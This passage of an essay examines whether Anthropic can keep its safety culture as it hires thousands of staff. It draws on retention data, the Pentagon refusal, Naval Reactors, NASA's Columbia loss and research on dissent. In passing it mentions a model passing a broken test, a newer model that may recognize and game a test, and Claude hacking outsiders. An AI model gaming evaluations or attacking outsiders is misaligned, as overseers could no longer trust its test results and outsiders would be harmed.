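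The 80% figure covers only people who had joined by May 2023. Anthropic had 85 employees that January and 300 later in the year, so the figure describes perhaps 150 people, many of them from the AI safety community. It does not cover the thousands who joined later. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also makes the general point that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new rate for any of the labs.

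Zeki's ratio of 22 hires to each departure is more recent, but a company can improve that ratio by hiring faster. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff a year, but one hires 20% and the other 100%, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, although people are equally likely to leave either. Combining Zeki's ratios with its growth rates gives a rough but fairer comparison, and on that basis people do tend to stay at Anthropic. About 4% of its researchers and engineers left in a year, compared with about 14% of OpenAI's. SignalFire's 2026 figure for engineers at the big technology companies is about 9%.

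A retention rate doesn't show whether employees stay for the mission or for the money. The average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price. An engineer who would lose millions in unvested shares by resigning has a good reason to stay until they vest, whatever she thinks of the company's safety record.

Recruits have the same mixture of reasons. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Some of those who moved surely preferred Anthropic's approach to safety. But current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one reason colleagues had been leaving was the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public.

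High retention might even weaken a safety norm. In Schneider's model and in Harrison and Carroll's simulation, a culture stays strong partly because people who don't fit it leave. Valuable shares give those people a reason to stay, keep quiet and train newcomers. We will know more once employees have been free to sell their shares for a year or two. If the people who then leave are mainly those who cared least about safety, the norm could get stronger even though retention fell.

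DeepMind's recent losses show another way attrition can change a culture. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The AlphaFold2 paper, which described the lab's protein-structure system, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. The norms affected were mostly about publishing and open-ended science, so these departures are weak evidence about safety. But newcomers now have fewer people to ask about how the lab used to settle arguments.

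DeepMind also faces a handover from a founder, which Anthropic has so far avoided. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. It is much too early to tell how this will affect the lab's safety norms, but the next few years at DeepMind may show whether such norms last after a founder hands over control.

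### The Pentagon refusal

Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to give the Pentagon the terms it wanted is the best evidence that the company's early norms have lasted. Anthropic put a principle ahead of a large customer, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. The refusal makes it easier to believe what Amodei wrote in November, according to Fore, that Anthropic had at times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

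The decision is good evidence about the founders, but they set the early norms and still run the company, so it can't show that the norms have passed to anyone else. Better evidence would be what a manager hired in 2025 did about a faulty test when no founder was in the room and no newspaper would ever write about it.

A lab's leaders can be a poor guide to what its staff believe. Despite OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their executives to stand with Anthropic, Meyer reports. Anthropic's refusal could be just as misleading about its own employees, many of whom may not share their leaders' position.

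Supporting the refusal also took little courage inside Anthropic, because most of the staff were agreeing with their chief executive and nearly all their colleagues. An employee who thought the company should have taken the contract needed more courage to say so.

The refusal may still help to pass the norm on. Anthropic has grown so fast that more than two-fifths of its staff in September had probably joined after the refusal. They can point to it when someone tells them that the company would never turn down money for a principle, much as Weber's entrants could see that the group had picked high numbers before. Meyer argues that standing by a principle helps a company recruit and keep people in a way that pay can't replicate. That seems right for people who already care, but the publicity will also have reached plenty of people who don't, and the base rate depends on both groups.

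Anthropic's registration filing contains formal protections for the mission. The company's stated public benefit purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. These provisions are valuable because they could stop a future board from abandoning the mission outright, but they have much less influence on everyday behavior, such as whether a launch lead thanks someone for a bug report.

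The filing's pay figures are more relevant to who joins. Personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, up 486% on a year earlier. Headcount had only about tripled, so the company was spending nearly twice as much per employee as the year before, and much of the increase was in shares.

### The doubts of insiders

The most direct evidence against the methods comes from the five people who told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Their accounts are what we would expect if each group of new hires learned a slightly weaker version of the norm. Amodei has similar worries, although he has every reason to want the culture to look healthy.

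Still, five people can't show how widespread the problem is. Nolan heard from only three former employees. If staff across the company left at the same rate as its researchers, well over a hundred people left in the year before the article appeared. People who left unhappy are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than people who left happy with shares worth millions, who have good reasons to keep quiet. Current employees with complaints also have good reasons to keep quiet. The five accounts could therefore overstate or understate the problem, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

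"At times struggled" could also mean several things. It might mean that a sales team in its first month had never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That kind of gap happens at any company that grows fast, and better onboarding could fix it. It might instead mean that safety researchers lost arguments they would once have won, which would be much more serious because people would have learned the norm and then found that it no longer worked.

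Amodei has warned staff internally about newer employees' motives, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). He is well placed to judge them, since he talks to many recruits. But he has a reason to give this warning whether or not motives have got worse, because complaining about people who come for the money tells employees how he wants them to behave. The co-founder who would rather have served rice and beans was doing the same when the company had about forty people.

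Whether new hires follow a safety norm depends less on their motives than the warning suggests. An engineer who joined for the shares will report a broken test if she expects her colleagues to thank her for it and to think badly of her if she hides it, while one who joined to save the world may keep quiet if the last person who spoke up was moved to dull work. People who came for the money become a danger when there are enough of them to determine how the team reacts. If six people on a team of eight mainly want the launch to go well for the share price, an engineer who finds a broken test will probably expect them to be unhappy if she reports it.

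Anthropic could check whether the norm is weakening by comparing the share of each year's hires who report a planted fault after six months in the job. If 80% of the 2024 hires had reported it and only 60% of the 2026 hires did, that would be a clear warning, even if all of them could recite the norm. The lab would have to compare people after the same length of service, because 2023 hires who do better today may have had three years to learn the tests, and those who never reported anything may have left.

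## A comparison: the US Navy's reactor programme and NASA

Naval Reactors, the organization responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, has been passing on its safety norms since 1948, compared with about five years for Anthropic. In a benchmarking report, NASA (2003) counted more than 107,000 sailors who had qualified to operate the Navy's reactors, and over 5,400 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The Naval Reactors schools were training about 3,000 students a year, slightly fewer than Anthropic hired in the year to September 2026, so safety norms can survive an intake of thousands of newcomers a year.

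NASA began the comparison in 2002 to learn from the Navy. Before the comparison was finished, the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing seven astronauts. Investigators concluded that only traces of NASA's once robust safety programme remained.

### Rickover's interviews

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors, ran it for 34 years and insisted on interviewing every officer who wanted to join. In his 1953 speech *Engineering Opportunities*, given before the first nuclear submarine went to sea, he said he had interviewed about 1,000 engineers for jobs over 15 years. Estimates of his career total vary but run into the thousands.

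Rickover's interviews were famously unpleasant. A former applicant recalls in Positively Naperville's *Nuclear Notes* (2026) that one leg of his chair was shorter than the others, so he wobbled. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* instead describes Rickover shortening the front legs so that candidates slid forward. The applicant thinks Rickover was testing whether people would resist superiors who wanted them to cut corners.

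Rickover's deputy in the early 1960s gives a fuller account in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three staff members interviewed each candidate first and wrote separate assessments before they could compare notes. They looked for intelligence, hard work, technical interest and commitment to the Navy. Rickover then demanded complete candour and disliked answers he thought were meant to please him. One young officer turned down a place because he wanted to study in Switzerland, then came back a few days later, having changed his mind. Rickover told him it was too late and threw him out, but accepted him two days later, apparently because he liked the man's independence.

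Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates to imagine a sacrifice, whereas Rickover, who was powerful and bad-tempered, watched whether candidates would contradict him in person. His test is much closer to what an engineer has to do when the launch lead says a bug can wait. But his deputy was not a neutral judge of how well the method worked, and unpredictable interviews generally predict performance poorly. The method also gave Rickover enormous power, because a submariner he rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine.

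### What came after the interview

Admiral Rickover never interviewed most of the people who operated the reactors, so an interview with him can't be what made them careful. Enlisted sailors got in with a high school diploma, an interest in the programme and good scores on aptitude and entrance tests.

In his *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told Congress that operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. They spent six months learning theory at nuclear power school, then moved to a working reactor on land. On board, they had to qualify again for each job, with experienced sailors signing for what they had shown they could do. The checks continued for as long as they served, as NASA found:

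| Check | Who faces it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination on board | Nuclear operators on most ships | At least monthly |
| Requalification | Operators, except the ship's three most senior officers in charge of the plant | Every two years |
| Examination by a visiting board, with drills and interviews | The ship's whole engineering department | Every year |
| Captain's letter to the director of Naval Reactors | The captain | Every three months, or monthly during maintenance |

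The director also received a report on every significant incident, and on many that seemed trivial. Government auditors who read 1,700 reports from the land-based reactors found reports of things like blown fuses and loose wires. Instructors taught future captains that this mattered because people who deal with tiny leaks of radioactivity won't have to deal with enormous ones. To make the point, they had one speaker discuss enormous amounts of radioactivity and the next discuss tiny amounts.

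In the Navy's reactor programme, headquarters engineers who couldn't agree on a technical decision put their objections in writing, and the director considered both sides. If nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections themselves. An engineer who had written half a page about truncated questions could have submitted it through this process.

Rickover told Congress that a successful programme works as "an integrated whole of many factors", and he complained that people always wanted to know his one trick. Another admiral, whose ships kept having engineering problems, once asked for a copy of a single procedure for finding faulty equipment, but it didn't help him. A lab that copied only Rickover's interview would make the same mistake. It might not learn enough from his writing either. Yang writes in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* that Rickover thought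 it was impossible to teach management by writing about it.

### Seven years of shared answers

In February 2014, someone offered answers to a written test to a sailor who was trying to qualify as an instructor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The sailor told superiors (Los Angeles Times, *Navy investigating a cheating scandal of its own*, 2014). The Navy's leaders announced the problem the day after they heard about it (Department of Defense press briefing, 2014). They first suspected about 30 of 150 watch-standers (Garamone, *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, 2014).

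Investigators eventually implicated 78 enlisted sailors and found that the cheating went back to at least 2007, CBS News reported. Bradley (2014) writes in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* that a "Pencil File" of old examinations and answer keys probably went missing between 2004 and 2006, and that sailors passed it around for at least seven years. The Navy expelled 34 of the sailors and opened criminal investigations into ten others. Investigators cleared the commanders of "wishful blindness", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

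The Navy's programme relied heavily on examinations but had failed to detect cheating in them. In 2003, headquarters was evaluating training sites every two years. If it kept to that schedule, its inspectors visited Charleston about three times while the file was circulating.

Admiral John Richardson, then the programme's director, said the sailor who reported it "recognized that this was wrong", according to Military Times (2014). The investigators' explanation was less flattering. They wrote that the sailor had seen news reports about cheating at an Air Force missile base, and that the fear of being caught finally outweighed the influence of peers (PBS quotes the passage). Both explanations could be true. The sailor was trying to join the group, and some of the courage to speak up came from seeing what had happened to people elsewhere.

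These sailors could have recited the Navy's norms, because they were teaching them or about to. But they had also learned from their colleagues a second norm, that people at Charleston helped one another through the test. The Southeast Missourian reported that some of the accused had supplied answers to others rather than cheating to pass themselves. The exam results looked fine throughout, much as the AI model in the engineer's case passed a test that no longer measured anything.

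Richardson said there was never any question that the reactors were operating safely, according to AccessWDUN. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the reactors had wide safety margins and operators faced many other checks. The accused sailors told him that they saw little risk of getting caught and that the site put its instructors under a lot of stress. He promised to ease the pressure and strengthen ethics training. Easing the pressure seems more useful, because the sailors already knew that cheating was wrong.

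### How NASA lost its norms

A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture and organization as much as the foam. According to the board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA officials first said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that NASA no longer acted on this norm, though its officials could still state it.

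While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The board wrote that this reversed the requirement to prove that an operation is safe. Worried engineers at two NASA centres emailed one another, but their emails never reached the mission's managers. The team's damage assessment took 40 minutes to present at one meeting and was given three minutes at the next. One slide in the assessment mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything the engineers' damage model had been tested on.

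Some of the engineers who ran that model were new to the job. Boeing had recently moved the work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston team worked without guidance from the California engineers, and nobody called them for help. NASA had predicted that the move would increase the risk. A lab that reorganizes its testing team could lose experienced people in the same way, even if its headcount stays the same.

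Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, another case of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described after the Challenger accident. The safety staff, whose job was to object, were largely silent. The shuttle programme they oversaw also funded them, and one official had four overlapping roles that required him to give an independent opinion of his own work. In 1986, 1990 and 1999, reviewers had told NASA to make its safety staff independent. The flawed practices had lasted almost 20 years, according to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003).

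### What the board admired in the Navy

The Navy's submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed and flooded the engine room, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to give "maximum reasonable assurance" (Eccles 2014, *A Culture of Safety*) that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had a new certificate.

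SUBSAFE has clear requirements and rarely grants waivers, and a separate organization checks compliance. By contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

NASA's benchmarking team traced this to how the two organizations wrote their rules. The Navy set the minimum requirements it needed for safety and enforced them, while NASA set ambitious goals, knew it would miss many of them and relied on waivers. AI labs face the same choice when they write safety policies. If a lab promises more than it can deliver, its staff will learn to expect exceptions. But the Navy could safely write modest rules because it had a good idea of what safety required.

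The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board said that both Navy programmes already separated these roles. The benchmarking team, however, thought Naval Reactors' structure was closer to the shuttle programme's than to SUBSAFE's, with project officers and technical heads all reporting to one director. Naval Reactors had no separate safety office with a veto, because every engineer was responsible for safety. A lab therefore can't expect to get the Navy's results just by reorganizing.

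The Navy also taught its people about other organizations' failures. Starting in 1996, it gave more than 5,000 of them a seminar on the Challenger accident. NASA had no comparable training for its own new engineers. In May 2003, three months after losing Columbia, NASA sent 15 senior managers to the Navy's seminar.

### How far the comparison holds for AI labs

The Navy's reactor technology changes slowly. By 2003, Naval Reactors had developed 27 reactor designs in 55 years, and it avoided changing a design without a clear benefit. Its reactors were also designed to fail slowly enough for the crew to respond, so some of its safety record is due to engineering rather than culture. Anthropic often launches new products and features. Nobody has a complete list of the ways its next model could go wrong, and a staff exam on its systems written two years ago would be out of date.

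This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Rickover told Congress that there were no standards or codes for naval reactors when he started, so his staff had to develop them. They used familiar materials and left large margins for error. A lab could do something similar, but only by launching less often.

The Navy also has more power over its people than an AI lab does. It could order an officer to attend an interview he hadn't asked for, and engineers at headquarters committed themselves for five years. AI researchers can join a rival within a month, so it's harder to put them through a year of training. But a lab that ignores their warnings may also lose them, while a sailor who loses faith in his commanders can't leave as easily.

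Naval Reactors had no commercial competitor, and its main contractors earned fixed fees with no bonuses. It did face pressure to make its reactors smaller, lighter and cheaper. Rickover refused to remove 100 tons of radiation shielding from a typical submarine, because the ship would have been only 2% lighter while the crew's exposure rose tenfold. If a lab's chief executive makes a similar decision, a competitor may launch first. However, NASA had no commercial rival for the shuttle either, and it still let its safety norms weaken under pressure from budgets and the space station's schedule. Competition makes safety norms harder to keep, but a lab without competitors could still lose them.

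Finally, the Navy knew what it was trying to achieve. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that the first nuclear risk analyses established how much risk society would accept, whereas there is no such agreement for AI. They write that labs meanwhile argue for risk tolerances that reflect a supposed arms race. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want to draw on nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields to set out which safety documents labs should produce. These would make it easier to see what a lab had tested, but people would still have to decide what result was good enough.

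This matters less to the engineer than it seems. People can argue about whether a model should refuse 95% or 99% of dangerous requests, but no reasonable standard allows a lab to count a response to half a question. Much of what the Navy teaches is about faults like this.

### What a lab could borrow

Rickover's personal interviews wouldn't work at Anthropic's current size. If Amodei spent 20 minutes with each of the roughly 3,500 people the company hired in a year, he would need 22 hours a week, not counting interviews with candidates he rejected. The Navy's year of training is even less realistic, because at the rate Anthropic has been growing, most of its staff would still be in training.

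Repeated requalification would be much easier. Twice a year, Anthropic could run the onboarding exercise with the invented safety test for all its staff, again in groups of five for an hour. For 5,300 employees, this would take about 2,120 hours of instructors' time a year, or roughly one full-time job. The Charleston case suggests that instructors should invent new faults each time, because somebody will eventually share the old answers, and that people from outside the team should do the marking.

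The lab could also give each safety test an owner who isn't responsible for the launch date and is the only person who can waive a failure. The engineer would then report the truncated questions to the owner, and the launch lead couldn't dismiss them as probably harmless. Some evidence supports such independent checks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of the Air Force's expendable rockets failed when the independent Aerospace Corporation verified its launches, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two sectors may have differed in other ways, so the checks probably don't explain the whole gap.

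Independence is harder to arrange at a lab whose staff own shares in it. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers faced no cost or schedule pressure, but the person responsible for a safety test at Anthropic might hold millions of dollars in shares that could fall if the launch were delayed, even if they reported to nobody on the launch team. For the most important tests, the lab would need at least one examiner who owned no shares.

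## Whether screening for mission narrows dissent

An examiner who owns no shares in the lab may still miss what her colleagues miss, because she passed the same culture interview. Critics worry that screening for mission makes staff more alike, that similar people raise fewer objections, and that some of the missing objections would have made the lab safer. Any of these three claims could be wrong.

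### Two kinds of dissent, and silence

Dissent within the mission is disagreement about how to pursue the organization's purpose. The engineer dissents mildly in this way when she reports the truncated questions, and again a year later when she argues that the newest model can recognize the test. Both times she accepts the lab's purpose. Dissent about the mission is disagreement about whether that purpose, or the organization's claim to serve it, is sound. For example, a colleague might say that nobody should build the next model at all, and that a better test would only make the launch look more respectable.

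A lab can be open to the first kind but much less open to the second. In October 2026, Amodei replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, an outside critic who had listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed the company could have handled three of them better. One of the three concerned a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day".

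But Amodei defended the looser Responsible Scaling Policy and treated the huge computing deals as ordinary business. He wrote that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's "basic theory of change", which is that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry and can do this far better from the frontier. A critic who accepts that theory can get Amodei to admit that a letter was a mistake, but rejecting the theory amounts to asking him to run a different kind of company.

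Silence can hide both kinds of dissent. Suppose eight people sit through a launch meeting and nobody objects. All eight may agree, or three may think the launch is a mistake but stay quiet because one is exhausted, one is waiting for her shares to vest and one assumes he has misunderstood something. The minutes would be the same either way. Screening changes how many people agree, while pay, deadlines and the launch lead's temper affect how many of the others speak. A lab that mistakes silence for agreement may change whom it hires when it should make it easier for people to object in meetings.

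### How alike a mission screen makes people

In *Personality and Organizations* (1998), Schneider and three colleagues tested his model's prediction that organizations grow more uniform. Using personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations, they found that managers in the same organization were more alike than chance would explain. The study couldn't separate the effects of hiring from those of departures, and it measured personality, not opinions. But a mission screen targets opinions more directly than most interviews do, so it probably has some effect on them.

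Some of the narrowing of dissent happens before any interview. Anthropic drew its first employees largely from the AI safety community, but prominent members of that community broke with the company in the months before it sold shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed." People who believe that are unlikely to apply, yet they are the best equipped to dissent about the mission because they understand the risk and doubt that the company is reducing it.

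A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 30% of able applicants doubt that a careful company should be at the frontier, and interviewers pass 40% of these doubters and 80% of those who accept the idea. Doubters then make up about 18% of the people who pass. If half of the doubters also stop applying, their share falls to about 10%, even though the interviewers are as open-minded as before.

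Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's interviewers mark doubters down. Pelaez's coaching guide advises candidates against agreeing with everything the company believes, which suggests that reasoned criticism helps. A Bloomberg reporter said on air that Anthropic wants people who are odd in many ways and who push back, whereas many companies use the culture interview to screen out odd candidates. But she added that Anthropic has a very defined sense of its culture and looks for particular people to fit it.

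Two rejected candidates seem to have run into that second requirement. One is the anonymous candidate who felt that the conversation tested viewpoints more than skills. According to Republic World, this person gave an answer that wasn't limited to any one company, and the recruiter reacted with unexpected force, as though Anthropic were one of the few organizations taking long-term risks seriously. Anthropic also reportedly turned down a researcher who had raised nearer-term harms from AI.

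These accounts are compatible with the coach's. An interviewer might enjoy hearing that the company's latest safety report was too vague, which is dissent within the mission, but take offense at the suggestion that the company isn't especially important, which is close to dissent about the mission itself.

Still, neither candidate was necessarily rejected for their views. Either may have done badly in a technical round, or argued poorly for a view the interviewer would have welcomed if it were argued well. If Anthropic did reject the researcher for caring about nearer-term harms, it probably made a mistake. Someone who worries about a model giving bad advice to a patient next month has a good reason to read test logs carefully, and may notice faults that a colleague focused on humanity's long-term future would dismiss as minor.

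Anthropic has also hired someone who published his doubts. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, in the autumn of 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before he started, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which he wrote that he wasn't confident Anthropic was the best place for his work. He had shown the post to the company's communications staff, though he said he was speaking only for himself. His doubt was fairly gentle, and he was a well-known writer whom the company wanted, so a programmer with sharper doubts and no reputation might fare worse.

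How much this matters depends on what people end up having in common. In *Duality in Diversity*, Matthew Corritore, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava (2020) distinguished two kinds of cultural diversity: colleagues disagreeing with each other about what their organization is like, and each person holding a wide range of ideas about it. They used software to identify cultural themes in employees' online reviews of nearly 500 publicly traded companies. Disagreement between colleagues was associated with worsening profits, while a wider range of ideas within individuals was associated with more success in patenting and higher market valuations.

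On that evidence, a lab might screen for agreement on a few norms, such as that a broken test stops a launch, while looking for people who carry several competing ideas about how AI could go wrong. Its staff would then coordinate well without all thinking alike. However, the companies with broad-minded reviewers may have been more inventive for other reasons, and patents don't show whether employees raise objections. Someone with many ideas about alignment could still have considered only one view on whether the lab should exist.

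### Whether people who are alike object less

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis studied disastrous decisions by American governments, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that close-knit groups under pressure come to value agreement so much that members suppress their doubts. He called this groupthink, and the idea became famous much faster than researchers could test it.

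The later evidence is mixed, and it gives the least support to the idea most relevant to hiring, that the choice of members leads to groupthink. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historical accounts of decisions that Janis had discussed. They found that faults in how a group worked, such as a leader who wasn't impartial or the lack of a methodical procedure, predicted groupthink, but how close-knit the group was did not. In an experiment for *Groupthink* (2001), Marlene Ahlfinger and James Esser found that groups whose leaders pushed their own preferred solution discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink. Making up a group entirely of people predisposed to conform made no reliable difference.

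A launch lead who opens the meeting by saying that the model is ready may suppress more objections than the culture interview does. But this evidence comes from students doing a short task, who had no shares and no history together.

Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled experiments in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making* and found that groups tended to make worse decisions when their members were bound by liking one another, but better ones when they were bound by commitment to the task. A mission screen that works as intended selects for commitment to the task, while one that rewards candidates for reading the right blogs selects for mutual liking.

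Screening could still matter a great deal by removing a dissenter's allies. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another, after his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the error in about a third of their answers. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the error only about a quarter as often.

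A doubter at a lab therefore needs at least one other doubter nearby. With the invented numbers above, a team of eight drawn at random from the applicants has about a three in four chance of including two or more people who doubt that the lab should be at the frontier. If interviewers halve the doubters' pass rate, the chance falls to a little over two in five, and if half of the doubters also stop applying, it falls to less than one in five. The lab would still employ hundreds of doubters, but many of them would be alone on their teams.

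Vendrov seems to have been in roughly that position. In his first weeks he suppressed doubts about alignment research, which were dissent within the mission. In December a friend told him that he obviously wasn't happy at the company.

Vendrov later developed a much deeper objection. He lay awake one night over a Twitter post in which a stranger asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat". He thought it was because governments and corporate customers find such a character useful, and he feared a world full of them. This was dissent about the mission, or very near it, but he didn't take it to his manager or the co-founder who had persuaded him to join. He messaged the stranger, then talked to one of the stranger's friends. Afterwards he considered reporting the conversation to Anthropic's security staff, but decided he hadn't shared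 anything confidential.

He published this in October 2026, about three and a half years after the events. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, he writes that a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him at the company. Losing arguments to brilliant colleagues is a different explanation, but both may be true, and neither involves anybody threatening him.

His memoir is decent evidence that a lab can hire a dissenter, welcome criticism and still not learn what he thinks. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "fit", because an observer in the spring of 2023 would have seen a committed employee who kept his desk by the window when his team moved.

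### Whether the missing objections matter for safety

An objection can be useful even when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever succeeded. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when none of them favoured the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

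A colleague who thinks the lab shouldn't exist could have a similar effect on a discussion of a safety test. Even if she is wrong about the lab, when she says the model is probably pretending, someone has to explain how they know it isn't. A team whose members all started from the same view might not ask for that explanation. But the students had no stake in the outcome and no reason to resent the person who prolonged the meeting, so the benefit could be smaller for a team working late the day before a launch.

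Jesper Sørensen's *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002) tested when a strong culture helps a company as a whole. He used a survey in which managers rated rival companies on traits such as whether each had a recognizable style and had seriously tried to make its managers follow a creed. Companies with strong cultures had steadier results than others in relatively stable industries, but that advantage disappeared in volatile ones.

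Sørensen's explanation is that people who agree on how things are done are good at gradual improvement but less likely to notice when the whole approach has stopped working. This fits the contrast with the US Navy, which changed its reactors slowly and so could benefit for decades from teaching everybody the same habits. AI labs work in an extremely volatile industry. A lab whose staff think alike might be excellent at fixing its current safety test but slow to see that the next model has made the test worthless.

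The result is easy to overstate because Sørensen measured how steady companies' financial performance was, which is different from whether they avoid disasters. He found that the benefit of a strong culture disappeared in volatile conditions, not that a strong culture did harm. A strong culture can also include a norm of disagreement, and the survey would have counted the culture of a company where everyone followed that norm as a strong one.

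### Why believers may object more

Defenders of mission screening can accept most of this and still think screening increases dissent. If the launch lead dismisses the truncated questions, an engineer who joined to prevent a catastrophe has far more reason to object than one who joined for the salary, and she can quote the company's own promises in her objection.

On this view, a lab that stopped screening for mission would mostly hire people who have no opinion about it. These hires would make the staff more varied in one sense, but they would not add disagreement to launch meetings.

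The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic version of this argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When leaving is easy, the first people to notice the decline tend to go, and the organization loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps them there for a while, which gives them a reason to speak up. Voice also carries more weight when everyone knows the speaker could leave. By this account, an AI researcher with offers from three rivals is in a strong position to influence her lab, provided she cares enough about it to speak up before leaving.

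Experiments give the idea some support. In *Loyal Deviance* (2010), Dominic Packer and Alison Chasteen found that people who identified strongly with a group were more willing than weakly identified members to challenge one of its norms when they thought about how it harmed the group. Strongly identified members kept quiet when they thought only about their own interests.

But loyalty can also stop people reporting what they see. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013), describes five studies of when people report someone else's wrongdoing. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report it. Writing about the importance of fairness, rather than loyalty, also made people more willing to report wrongdoing and, in an online marketplace, more likely to report a fellow worker.

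The two findings fit together if people can be loyal to different things. An engineer loyal to the purpose of making AI safe will see hiding a fault as a betrayal, while one loyal to her team, or to Anthropic as a company, may see reporting it as the betrayal. Culture interviews seem likely to pick up both kinds of loyalty, and an interviewer may have trouble telling them apart because both candidates will sincerely say they admire what the company is doing. The former employee who told the Washington Post that colleagues saw themselves as the responsible ones was describing how easily loyalty to the purpose turns into loyalty to the team or company.

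Hirschman also warned that loyal critics can stay too long. He had in mind officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the American government, each believing that the policy would be even worse without him. As things got worse, his presence seemed more necessary. Many safety researchers make a similar argument for working at a frontier lab. The argument may well be correct, but almost no bad news about the lab could refute it.

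### Two resignations and the colleagues who stayed

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He complained about how hard it was to let values govern actions, as someone who believed in those values would.

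Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressures on it, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

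That last point, from Coxon, is dissent about the mission itself. *State of AI* reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier in the year, attracted by its reputation for safety. If every candidate takes the culture interview, he had passed it within about the previous nine months, so the screen doesn't reliably keep out people who will later reject the company's strategy. *State of AI* suggests that a lab which deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes produce people who act on it.

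The response from colleagues was more unusual than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He also said the risk from current models was low, which many headlines left out. Other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

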